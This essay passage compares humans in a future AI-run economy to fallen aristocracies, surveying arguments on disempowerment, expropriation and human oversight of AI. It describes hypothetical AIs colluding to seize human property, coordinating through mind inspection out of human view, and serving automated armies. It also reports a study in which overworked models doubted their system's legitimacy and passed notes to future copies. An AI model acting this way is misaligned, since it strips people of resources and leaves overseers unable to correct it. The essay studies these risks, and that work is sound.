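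Other writers have repeated the comparison with less care. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) describes Oman and Saudi Arabia as oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths.

Drago and Laine also write about an aristocracy, but they worry that it would last. In one of their bad outcomes, the people who own capital when AI replaces labour become a permanent aristocracy, and nobody else can catch up.

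### Would the owners be safe?

Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, thinks shares in AI companies would not save anyone. He pictures a pyramid with AIs and robots doing all the work at the bottom, the state enforcing property rights at the top, and a thin layer of human owners in between. He writes that the old aristocracy at least provided army officers, but machines could both plan and fight wars, leaving the owners with no role.

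Borretti argues that in a war, the state would want the owners' factories and could take them. When a government seizes businesses today, output usually falls because people stop investing and working hard, but obedient AIs would keep working for whoever owned them next. He applies the same reasoning to presidents and generals. They would be the slowest part of any government, so states that left decisions to AI would defeat states that did not.

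He admits that his case against the owners depends on the rich having little political power. States have not always seized what they safely could. After 1918, Germany's former princes had no army or public role, and the country could have kept using their forests without them, yet courts and voting rules protected much of their property. The princes also benefited because people with small farms and savings feared for their own property. If most people in an AI-run economy owned nothing, the owners would have fewer such allies.

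Trammell and Patel argue that extra capital used to be of little use without extra workers, just as a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. When the rich saved more, returns on capital therefore fell and wages rose, which limited inequality. Robots that could replace workers would remove that limit. Nearly all income would then go to the owners of capital, and nearly all capital would eventually belong to those who started rich, saved the most and took the right amount of risk, or to their heirs.

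They do not think this outcome is inevitable. They recommend a progressive tax on capital, which they think a democracy could justify more easily once it no longer had to reward hard work. But the tax would be harder to collect, because owners could build robot factories in any country without needing workers there.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replied within a week in *Dos Capital*. He agreed that the conclusion follows from their assumptions, but objected that they had not stated the most doubtful ones. Under those assumptions, humans would remain the main owners and make sensible decisions about investments they barely understood, and somebody would enforce their property rights, even over whole galaxies.

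Mowshowitz expects problems whether or not AIs can own property. If they can, the ones that invest best will end up with nearly all the capital. If they can't, they will struggle to do business, and the property system may stop working. He also thinks AIs might eventually agree to take human property while respecting one another's.

Guive Assadi argues more hopefully in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs with property would not want to make expropriation normal, because each would fear being next. German conservatives successfully appealed to that fear in 1926. But a similar warning did not save the Indian princes' payments, and AIs could presumably distinguish human property from their own as easily as investors distinguished a privy purse from a government bond. Humans would be safer if AIs' wealth depended on human claims, as Japanese banks depended on the samurai's bonds.

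Trammell and Patel also suggest that people who aren't useful can still have power if they can cause enough destruction. They mention engineered viruses as an extreme example, and hope that a society could find some milder threat that would give everyone a say. In a comment on their essay, Kulveit replied that viruses mostly endanger humans, so they would hardly threaten a state that ran on machines. A state would also have good reason to control or shrink a population that could do serious damage, the same danger that the Janissaries' weapons had put them in.

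Kulveit has since criticised this kind of economics more generally in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, arguing that economists usually change one or two facts about the world and assume that society will otherwise work as it does now. His criticism applies to anyone who assumes courts will keep enforcing human property rights, but it also weakens confident forecasts that they will not.

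### Losing power without becoming poor

A smaller share of a much larger economy can still be worth more. Suppose that in each round of the earlier example, the economy grows by 10 per cent and the human share shrinks by 1 per cent. After 69 rounds, humans own half of an economy 718 times as large, so they are about 359 times richer than when they owned all of it.

Millidge thinks something like this happened to the aristocracy. Many descendants of great lords have far less power than their ancestors, but they have modern medicine and can travel easily. He would rather be a minor rich person with a country house today than a powerful lord several centuries ago. He thinks humans could likewise lose control of the economy while living better than today's billionaires. Mowshowitz, who expects a worse outcome, says he would happily let others own galaxies if he were a thousand times richer and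 his family did not age.

This comparison works best for countries like Britain, where landowners declined peacefully. It leaves out the families who lost everything in Russia in 1917 or died at Xi'an in 1911. Some things, such as land, also stay scarce as the economy grows. If the economy and land prices both grow 718-fold while humans become 359 times richer, humans can afford half as much land as before.

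Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They warn that AIs could outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials even as virtual entertainment and drugs that make people feel good became abundant. Even relative disempowerment would worry them, because people could no longer direct resources towards what they wanted.

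### Weakness more than hatred

Most of these arguments rely on the leverage mechanism, in which a class becomes weak because nobody is hurt when it withdraws its service.

| Argument | Main mechanism |
|---|---|
| AI managers control companies that humans own | Leverage |
| States and firms no longer need human workers, taxpayers or soldiers | Leverage |
| A state can seize owners' shares without losing output | Leverage |
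| AIs take human property but respect one another's | Leverage |
| A basic income makes a state less competitive | Cost |
| Voters see inherited capital as unfair and tax it | Legitimacy |
| New AI owners gradually dilute the human share | None of the three |

Tocqueville's explanation depended on peasants hating to pay a lord who gave them nothing in return. Most of the AI arguments involve no such hatred. In them, a government could neglect its citizens just because it gained nothing by looking after them. The evidence that French peasants hated the tax collector at least as much as the lord therefore weakens Tocqueville's explanation, but not Kulveit's or Borretti's arguments. The best historical support for those arguments comes from cases such as the Palace Guard in 1912, which got far better terms than bannermen who had already surrendered.

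Cost looks less likely to bring down a functionless class in a fast-growing economy. The Ming imperial clan's stipends compounded while tax revenue stood still, but with AI-run production, output could grow much faster than transfers to humans. If those transfers began at 20 per cent of output and kept the same real value while output grew by 10 per cent a year, they would take less than 0.2 per cent of output after 50 years. Mowshowitz likewise thinks a very small tax could support everyone in comfort, but he calls such payments charity once the recipients have no leverage.

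The resentment in these arguments is mostly among humans. Trammell and Patel think people see income from inherited capital as less fair than wages, and Borretti doubts that people who had lost their jobs would defend billionaires against the state. He also suggests that a superintelligent machine might resent its makers for forcing it to serve them. Millidge makes the more modest claim that independent AIs would have a clear incentive to join forces against humans if humans took everything the AIs produced beyond their costs.

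## Where does the comparison between humans and fallen aristocracies fail?

Writers who compare humans to a declining nobility mostly expect humans to become weak rather than hated the way nobles were in Tocqueville's France. Several other differences make humans either safer or less safe than those nobles were.

| Fallen nobles | Humans in an AI-run economy | Effect on humans |
|---|---|---|
| Peasants resented paying them | AIs might resent nobody | Safer, unless AIs want the resources for something else |
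| Were a small minority | Would be the whole electorate, at least at first | Safer while AIs obey the law |
| Could take up new work and marry into the new elite | Could do no job better than an AI | Less safe |
| Had rivals who needed secure property too | AIs might protect only one another's property | Less safe |
| Fell when soldiers stopped obeying | Automated forces might always obey | Safer for whoever commands them, less safe for everyone else |

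### Who would play the peasants?

A French peasant who gave his lord a sheaf of grain had less to eat. An AI does not need food, so it loses nothing by growing grain for humans unless it wants the resources for something else. Developers can also try to train an AI to want to serve people. Lords could not train their peasants this way, although priests encouraged them to obey. If developers succeed, humans would be much safer than nobles were.

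Today's models can at least express a grievance. Andrew Hall's *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* describes 3,680 sessions in which models from three companies summarised a document for a manager. In half of them, the manager rejected adequate work five or six times without explaining why. Those models then expressed more doubt about the legitimacy of the system they worked in, by about 2 to 5 per cent on a seven-point scale. In a smaller follow-up, they wrote notes for future copies of themselves, and the copies expressed similar attitudes even though their own work was easy.

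Some sessions also gave a larger share of the pay to a human-operated system, the experiment's closest equivalent to paying a lord. Pay made little difference to the models' attitudes. So they objected more to pointless work than to somebody else's unearned share, which Tocqueville would not have predicted. But the pay may have meant nothing to them. Hall also accepts that the models may have been playing the part of an overworked person, and some showed signs of knowing they were in a study.

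AIs with aims of their own could take human property without resenting anyone. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of an online supplement to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that nobody calls a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs. The farmer doesn't hate the hen either. The nineteenth-century British settlers who took Tasmania may be a closer precedent for such AIs than French peasants. Guive Assadi calls Tasmania the most plausible case he knows of a total expropriation that benefited those who carried it out. He thinks negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. A lack of resentment would therefore protect humans from the legitimacy mechanism but not from the leverage mechanism.

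### Voting on the law

Nobles could lose a vote to other people, as the British peers eventually did, but if only humans could vote, AIs could not outvote them. Humans could then tax AI production to give themselves an income. *How to Count AIs* adds that such a tax might do little economic harm, because AIs may have no sense of leisure and so no reason to work less when taxed.

But votes protect people mainly from other voters. In Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, planters had a large say in the laws, while the enslaved, nearly nine-tenths of the population, had none. The planters' political rights did not stop the revolt of 1791. If AIs had interests of their own and no rights, a slave society would be a better comparison than an aristocracy. Assadi uses this comparison to argue for giving AIs rights, since slave revolts have often ended in massacres of free people.

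Humans might also stop using their votes to protect themselves. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend some of those profits on changing policy and public opinion, which would help them replace more people.

### No second career

Former samurai became officials, teachers and policemen. The Duke of Marlborough married the American railway heiress Consuelo Vanderbilt in 1895, and her family's money helped repair his palace. In China, the grandchildren of the old elite earned more than their neighbours, even though the revolution had taken their families' land.

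These families recovered because their members could do most jobs about as well as anyone else. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines transformative AI as AI that would let machines do every economically valuable task better than humans, without human help. A person who lost a job to such AI could not retrain for one that humans still did better.

Assadi suggested a way round this in episode 48 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026). He asked why engineers couldn't keep upgrading humans as they can AIs. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, replied that engineers can record everything an AI learned from and look at all its artificial neurons, which they can't do with a brain. A digital copy of a human mind might be as easy to upgrade as an AI, but that would not obviously help the people who remained biological.

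### Would AIs need a property system that includes humans?

The industrialists who overtook Britain's landowners had factories to protect, so they had good reason to respect other people's land. AIs might have a similar reason if they traded with humans. Salib and Goldstein think present law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side, a surprise attack gives the attacker 4 and the victim 0, and a war leaves both with 1. Each side then does better by attacking, whether the other stays peaceful (4 instead of 3) or attacks (1 instead of 0).

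If AIs could own property and make contracts, trade might raise the value of peace to 5, and neither side would then gain by attacking a peaceful partner. But Assadi points out that this solution assumes AIs will want to buy human labour. If humans have nothing to sell, the value of peace to the AIs falls back to 3.

Assadi's own argument, that each AI would fear being expropriated next, doesn't depend on trade. He supports it with the example of Russia between 1918 and 1921. After the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned grain, industrial output fell by about 80 per cent and the harvest by 40 per cent. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the peasants who lost their grain had grown it. Taking property from people who don't work can be much less damaging. After the Second World War, occupied Japan made absentee landlords sell their farmland for payments that inflation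 soon made almost worthless. Industrialists kept investing, and the economy grew quickly.

AIs might find it even easier to distinguish their own property from ours. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that they could inspect one another's minds for dishonesty, or jointly build a third AI that they both trusted, and that humans could do neither reliably. Assadi replies that neural networks are hard to read even for other AIs, and that one party could hide a flaw in a jointly built AI. He also notes that Amazon does not rob a man selling ice cream on a beach, despite being far more sophisticated. That comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because both are subject to the same police and courts.

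Assadi accepts that his argument fails if a single AI becomes powerful enough to act alone, since there would be no other AIs for it to alarm by seizing human property. He thinks a sudden leap to that level of power is unlikely, but if it happened, property rights would give humans very little protection.

### Why does nobody rob pensioners?

Pensioners are the most hopeful comparison, because they produce little and still keep their property. In Overcoming Bias' *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. A retired person has few skills to sell, so law-abiding neighbours matter most. In Overcoming Bias' *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he asked why workers don't dispossess the retired or the idle rich. His answers, and some other common ones, would not all apply to AIs.

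| Why workers leave pensioners alone | Would this bind an AI? |
|---|---|
| They expect to grow old | Only if it expects to become obsolete and would still want its property |
| They have elderly relatives | No, unless training gives it a similar attachment |
| Pensioners vote | Only if it obeys the law |
| Pensioners contributed when they were younger | Only if it cares what people deserve |
| Robbing one group would frighten others | Yes, if other AIs thought they might be next |
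| Pensioners have friends and business everywhere | Less and less, as AIs deal mainly with one another |

Assadi relies on the first reason. He imagines an economy with three grades of AI, in which humans do nothing useful. Filan objected that the AIs could agree to rob only those who do no work, which would leave even the weakest grade safe. Assadi replied that the weakest grade would not want to set that precedent, because better models would one day make it useless too.

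This is a good answer if AIs expect to be replaced and care about keeping their property after they stop working. But an AI that engineers can keep upgrading need not expect to be replaced, and Filan pointed out that a developer would rather build an AI with no wish to retire. Assadi was careful not to base his argument on AI retirement.

Family feeling has protected people when self-interest did not. Protests by relatives and clergy helped to persuade Hitler to halt the gassing of disabled patients in 1941, although doctors went on killing patients by other means. AIs have no family ties to humans. Developers might still train them to care about people, and if that worked, it could protect humans better than any calculation about precedent. The comparison with pensioners is reassuring mainly if such training succeeds.

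Hanson also observed that a group has to be rich enough to make organising everyone else against it worthwhile. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* similarly says that, at first glance, robbery is profitable when the property's value, minus the cost of taking it, exceeds what its owner would produce with it. Idle humans would produce almost nothing, so only the cost of the robbery would protect them. If the whole economy were worth 100 and the robbery cost 5, AIs would gain 35 if humans owned 40, but lose 3 if humans owned 2. Humans would be most tempting to rob if they stopped working while they still owned a great deal. The gradual dilution that worries Millidge could make their remaining property safer, provided the cost of taking it did not also fall.

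### When a few people own the AIs

The comparison has so far treated humans as a single group, but ownership could divide them. Human labour is naturally spread out, because nobody can own more than one brain, while the ownership of capital is concentrated. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* expects the ownership of AI services to be even more concentrated. A few owners might then live off machines that AIs manage for them, while the people around them have lost their wages.

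This is much closer to the position of the French nobles. The people with a grievance would be human, and they would see a small class with a large income and no work. Mass redundancies would also be the kind of sudden, widespread blow that Moore thought most likely to infuriate people. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects "anti-AI radicals" to form among people who lose their jobs or their independence. He sets "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the AI industry, against them. The owners would need the loyalists as allies, as German princes needed small farmers and savers in 1926.

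However, French peasants ended their dues largely by keeping their harvests, and a majority without jobs would have no harvest or labour to withhold. They could still vote for heavy taxes, and if governments enforced those taxes, the owners might decline as peacefully as the British peers did. The majority's motive would therefore closely resemble that of the peasants in 1789, but they would have fewer ways to act on it, and if elections failed, they would have to rely on force.

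### Revolt against an automated army

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, East Germany. The security forces had enough weapons to stop them but did not fire. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a dictator with an army and police force of loyal drones and robots would not have to worry about such restraint.

Machines could also be trained to refuse. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks the company's AI model, Claude, to see itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power has always needed, and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. In Stanford Graduate School of Business's *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy*, Hall objects that a document the company can change whenever it likes is not an effective safeguard.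 A government that wanted obedient weapons could also train its own AI.

The online essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* predicts that rulers could come to ignore mass protests, although lone hackers and saboteurs might still disrupt large systems. One reader replied that no number of robots could secure a mine against a hostile population unless the government was willing to kill or remove everyone nearby. That is probably right, but people's safety would then depend on the ruler's conscience. An automated massacre might need only a single order, without the many willing killers needed for the massacre at Xi'an.

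Surveillance and censorship have not made protest useless so far. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes how people in China protested against covid lockdowns in November 2022 by holding up blank sheets of paper, which made the protesters hard to suppress. On 7 December the government announced a sweeping relaxation of the restrictions. But the lockdowns were also straining the economy, and China needed its people back at work. In an AI-run economy, a government could keep people at home for much longer.

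Such an army would not make the owners entirely safe either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that insiders or hackers could take it over, so owners might lose their property to whoever controlled the weapons. The Ottoman sultans had a similar problem with the Janissaries.

### Would people wait until they were powerless?

Jedlička thinks this kind of revolt could come much earlier. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He says they include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, new political movements and changes in the law. He also doubts that AI would spread the same way everywhere, since Europe, China and the United States have very different institutions.

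His alternative is a "social singularity", in which people's expectations of powerful AI cause political upheaval before the technology arrives. This would give humans an advantage over nobles who noticed their weakness only when peasants had already revolted. Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in 2023 by striking while studios still needed them.

The best reply is that Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect those who resist to lose to those who don't. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One keeps human managers and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the other lets AIs manage and grows by 10 per cent. After 20 years the second economy is about four and a half times as large as the first and can afford a much stronger army.

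Jedlička's own examples partly support this reply. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and Parliament responded by making machine-breaking a capital offence. The farm labourers who smashed threshing machines from 1830 did better, and the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale. But farm labour was so cheap that the machines had saved farmers little. AI could save employers far more, so they would have a stronger reason to defy or evade a ban.

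Jedlička also concedes that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. His criticism still weakens any confident forecast of a smooth decline, because competition harms a country that resists alone much more than a group of countries that agree on limits. The countries would have to agree early, while their governments and companies still depended on people who could refuse to work or fight.

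## What functions could keep humans needed in an AI-run economy?

People can bargain for limits on AI only while somebody still needs them. Barrington Moore asked whether anything would go wrong if a lord stopped what he was doing, and the same question applies to people in an AI-run economy. But a useful lord could still lose his place to a cheaper captain, so it also matters whether AI could do the work as well as people do. Some needs exist only because of a rule, such as a law requiring a human signature, and a legislature can repeal such a law.

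How many people a function employs also matters. If AI companies always needed 10,000 human experts, those experts would have leverage, but everyone else would have none, like the Ming princes' distant cousins.

| Function | Would production or government stop without it? | Could AI do it as well? | What does the need rest on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and checking AI work | Much AI development would slow or stop today | Not yet, in many tasks | Fact now, perhaps only rules later |
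| Taking legal responsibility | Only where the law requires a person | Partly, if AIs can own property and pay damages | Mostly rules |
| Voting and consenting | No | It could predict votes but not give consent | Rules, backed by whatever people can withhold |
| Supplying preferences | No, machines can produce for other ends | It could estimate them | How developers train AIs |
| Work valued because a person does it | No | Not if buyers want a person | Fact, but about other people's tastes |
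| Consumer demand | No, if transfers pay for it | Yes, since states, companies and AIs can buy things | Rules |

### Steering and checking AI work

In late 2026, people are most clearly needed to direct AI and catch its mistakes. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported in October that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant speed-up in the AI research process from end to end.

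OpenAI also says that humans are "still central" to AI development. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete on their own 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in one area. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one technique, so the percentage could be quite different for another.

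The people who remain can hold up everything else. Quartz (2026) describes a study in which AI assistants increased the lines of code that developers wrote by 741 per cent, but finished releases by only 20 per cent. Reviewing, testing and managing releases still required human judgement. If the steps happen one after another, these figures fit a process in which writing code takes about 19 per cent of the time. Making that part 8.4 times faster saves about a sixth of the total, and even instant writing would raise releases by only 23 per cent. (This assumes the extra lines were as useful as the old ones, which is doubtful.)

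But this also gives companies a strong reason to automate the remaining steps, because they have little more to gain from faster writing. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent progress. He also said humans would keep oversight of the process (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). If AI stops needing human help, that oversight will depend on the company keeping its word.

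People might still want to check AI work after it has become better than theirs, much as a house buyer wants a surveyor who doesn't work for the seller. That would be a good reason for oversight, but production would continue without it. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code for its models ranks human control above capability and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. A model that gives up a task for this reason may well have been able to finish it without human control. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and, like Anthropic, it can change its own rules.

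### What would a human hour be worth?

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo works out what happens to wages if AI can do every kind of work and computing power grows without limit. He uses "bottleneck" for work that must expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing energy. "Supplementary" work, such as hospitality or crafts, can stay the same size while everything else grows.

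In his model, AI eventually does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, even the kinds people are relatively better at. If only people did some essential job, the amount of that work would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and it would hold the economy back. People can go on doing bottleneck work alongside AI, and some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

Wages do not fall to zero, because compute used to replace a worker cannot be used for anything else. Suppose it takes 3 units of compute to replicate an hour of a carpenter's work, and each unit could otherwise produce goods worth $10. The carpenter can then earn up to $30 an hour. Supplementary jobs that are not automated pay less than this limit, because otherwise it would be worth automating them.

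When all work is bottleneck work, total output in the long run is

Y = A(Q + H)

Here Q is the amount of compute, H is the compute needed to replicate all human work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Workers receive H/(Q + H) of all income. If H and Q are both 100, they get half. If Q grows to 9,900, they get 1 per cent, although their wages have not changed.

The same fraction measures their leverage, because it is the share of output that would disappear if everyone stopped working. Today's economy is different because labour and capital multiply each other's effect. In a standard textbook model, output is K^0.4 × L^0.6, where K is capital and L is labour, and workers receive 60 per cent of income. If half of them quit, output falls by 34 per cent, and if they all quit, it falls to zero. In Restrepo's economy, with a labour share of 1 per cent, losing half the workforce would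 reduce output by only 0.5 per cent. People could therefore all have decent jobs, yet a general strike would barely reduce output.

Restrepo also finds that total wages never fall below their level before AI, because a group of workers could always withdraw to an AI-free zone and produce what they produced before. He accepts that this fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for other scarce resources, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Neil Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less confident in *Discussion*, a response to his paper. They point out that he compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's workers already face some automation. They also warn that the owners of AI companies might become powerful enough to stop workers from being paid what their work adds. An AI-free zone would not protect workers if those owners could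 take its land.

Restrepo's conclusion also depends on abundant compute. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) notes that tasks people find easy, such as moving around and handling objects, can require far more compute than mathematics. If some essential physical job stayed too expensive to automate, people would still do it and labour would keep a substantial share of income.

Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) argues that labour's share of income can fall to zero only if machines become perfect substitutes for people or capital grows forever relative to labour. Such growth is hard to sustain because rapid progress makes last year's AI obsolete, so investors need higher returns to keep investing. Capital's share might rise to 70 per cent and stop there.

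These are good reasons to expect people to keep some leverage for longer than Restrepo's limit suggests, but mainly the people who could do the remaining jobs would have it. An economy that couldn't run without human electricians would also not yet be fully AI-run.

### Work that people want from a person

The technology analyst Ben Thompson is more optimistic. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he argues that people will keep paying for work because a human did it. He expects AI art to make human art more valuable, and he thinks nobody will impress a lover with perfect goods from a robot. He also notes that farming's share of American workers fell from 81 per cent in 1810 to about 1 per cent two centuries later, while people found new and better-paid work.

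The example of farming doesn't help much, because the machines that replaced farm workers could not do office jobs, while the AI Restrepo describes could do the new jobs too. The taste for human work is a better argument. People still watch sprinters, even though cars have been faster for more than a century. Thompson and colleagues likewise doubt that compute could replace athletes, since spectators pay partly to see human struggle.

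Restrepo replies with the example of an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is always available. He asks who would insist on a human instead, or would keep a sick child from a superhuman doctor because it lacked "the human touch". This argument is convincing when people mainly want a result, such as a cure, but much less so for sport or friendship, where they value the other person's involvement itself.

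So AI may never completely replace people in this kind of work. But if every singer went on strike, only other people would miss them, and a state that ran on machines would lose nothing. Audiences would also pay singers out of dividends or transfers, so the fees would move money between humans without bringing in more from the AI economy.

The exception would be a world in which a few people owned the AIs and wanted human company and entertainment, which everyone else could sell them. But the owners would not need many performers, because one podcaster can already reach an enormous audience. Ben Thompson gives this reach as a reason for optimism about his own career.

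### Would companies still need customers?

Kulveit and co-authors count consumer spending among the ways people influence the economy. Whether companies will always need people as customers depends on where those people get their money.

Suppose AI-run companies make goods worth 1,000. The state taxes them 200 and gives the money to citizens, who spend it on goods worth 200. If the state cancels the tax and the payments, the companies lose 200 in sales but save the 200 in tax that had funded those sales. They also keep the goods, or the machines and energy that would have made them, to use for something else.

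A lord who collected 10 coins from a village and spent them all on its grain would be doing much the same. The village would get its coins back, but it would have less to eat. A wage is different because the worker provides something in return and will stop if the employer stops paying.

Ending the transfers suddenly could hurt companies for a while, since a cereal factory can't quickly switch to making computer chips. Companies that sold to the public would lobby to keep the payments, which would give the recipients some allies, but this protection would weaken as factories switched to other products. Spending from dividends gives people no more leverage than spending from transfers, because if the state gave the shares to someone else, the new owner could spend the money instead.

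People might still be needed to give production a purpose. They are needed in Restrepo's model, but only because his formula for output, as Thompson and colleagues point out, combines what the economy can make with how much people value it. Real machines can build more machines, or weapons, whether or not anybody enjoys the result. AI could also use people's past choices to estimate what they want.

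If developers succeed in training AIs to serve people, human wishes could matter more than anything else in the economy. But they would matter because the AIs cared about them, and people would still have no way to stop production.

### Signing for the machine

Many laws require a human to be in charge. *How to Count AIs* notes, for example, that directors of a Delaware company must be natural persons. Utah is already relaxing such a requirement. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026) that an AI from Nolla Health can now prescribe acne treatments to new patients. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments, so the pilot shows little about more dangerous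 medicine, but it does show how a doctor's role in a decision can shrink in planned stages without being abolished.

Holding a person responsible also has a practical use, because the risk of losing money or going to prison gives people a motive to be careful. *How to Count AIs* proposes AI-run companies, or A-corps, that would give AIs a similar motive. If an A-corp caused harm, a court could take money and computing power that its AIs needed for their goals.

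Identifiable humans would have to own every A-corp, and courts could hold them responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. But owners who can't follow what their AIs do will rarely be able to prevent harm. If the scheme worked, the A-corps themselves would be liable for most of the damage. The human owners would be there because the law required them, and they would resemble the shareholders Tawney described, whom salaried managers had already replaced.

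An A-corp's owners would keep some power, because they could take its assets as dividends and close it down. Human voters could also ban AI from critical sectors or let only A-corps that had behaved well grow. But British landowners controlled Parliament too, and they lost that control once industrialists had overtaken them in wealth.

### Could people keep the vote and lose control?

Governments can function without elections, as dictatorships show, so people's right to vote depends on rules rather than on government needing their votes. Those rules are harder to repeal than most, because in a democracy the people who would lose the vote can vote against the change. The House of Lords had a similar safeguard in its veto, but it gave way in 1911 under the threat that enough new peers would be created to outvote the existing ones. Human voters could be outvoted in the same way if AIs were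 given the vote.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how people might lose control even while their elected representatives go on approving decisions. AI systems would write the recommendations, and fewer and fewer people would understand them well enough to object. In Sahoo's simulations, human institutions lose the ability to recover within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with the usual safeguards. Those figures come from equations Sahoo chose, not from observed institutions, so they are not much use as a forecast.

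Sahoo's remedy is to require slow human deliberation on the most important decisions, even if AI would decide faster, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they never use it. This argument is more modest and easier to believe than the claim that AI will always need human judgement. But the rule would mean accepting worse or slower decisions for as long as it lasts.

### Jobs that exist because the law requires them

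When the French crown reserved most officers' posts for old noble families, it protected their careers without making them indispensable. A law that put a human manager in every AI-run company could have a similar result. The managers would be paid to approve decisions they could not improve, and their employers would have a strong reason to lobby for repeal, especially if foreign competitors had no such law.

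A rule can do more if it makes people keep a skill. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027 because its committee thought AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but according to *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. This gives authors a reason to keep understanding the proofs, though it does not make them necessary for proving theorems. If nobody in the field understood the proofs, it would have no way to check AI's work for itself. Utah's weekly sample, likewise, will catch bad prescriptions only while some doctors still treat enough acne to recognise one.
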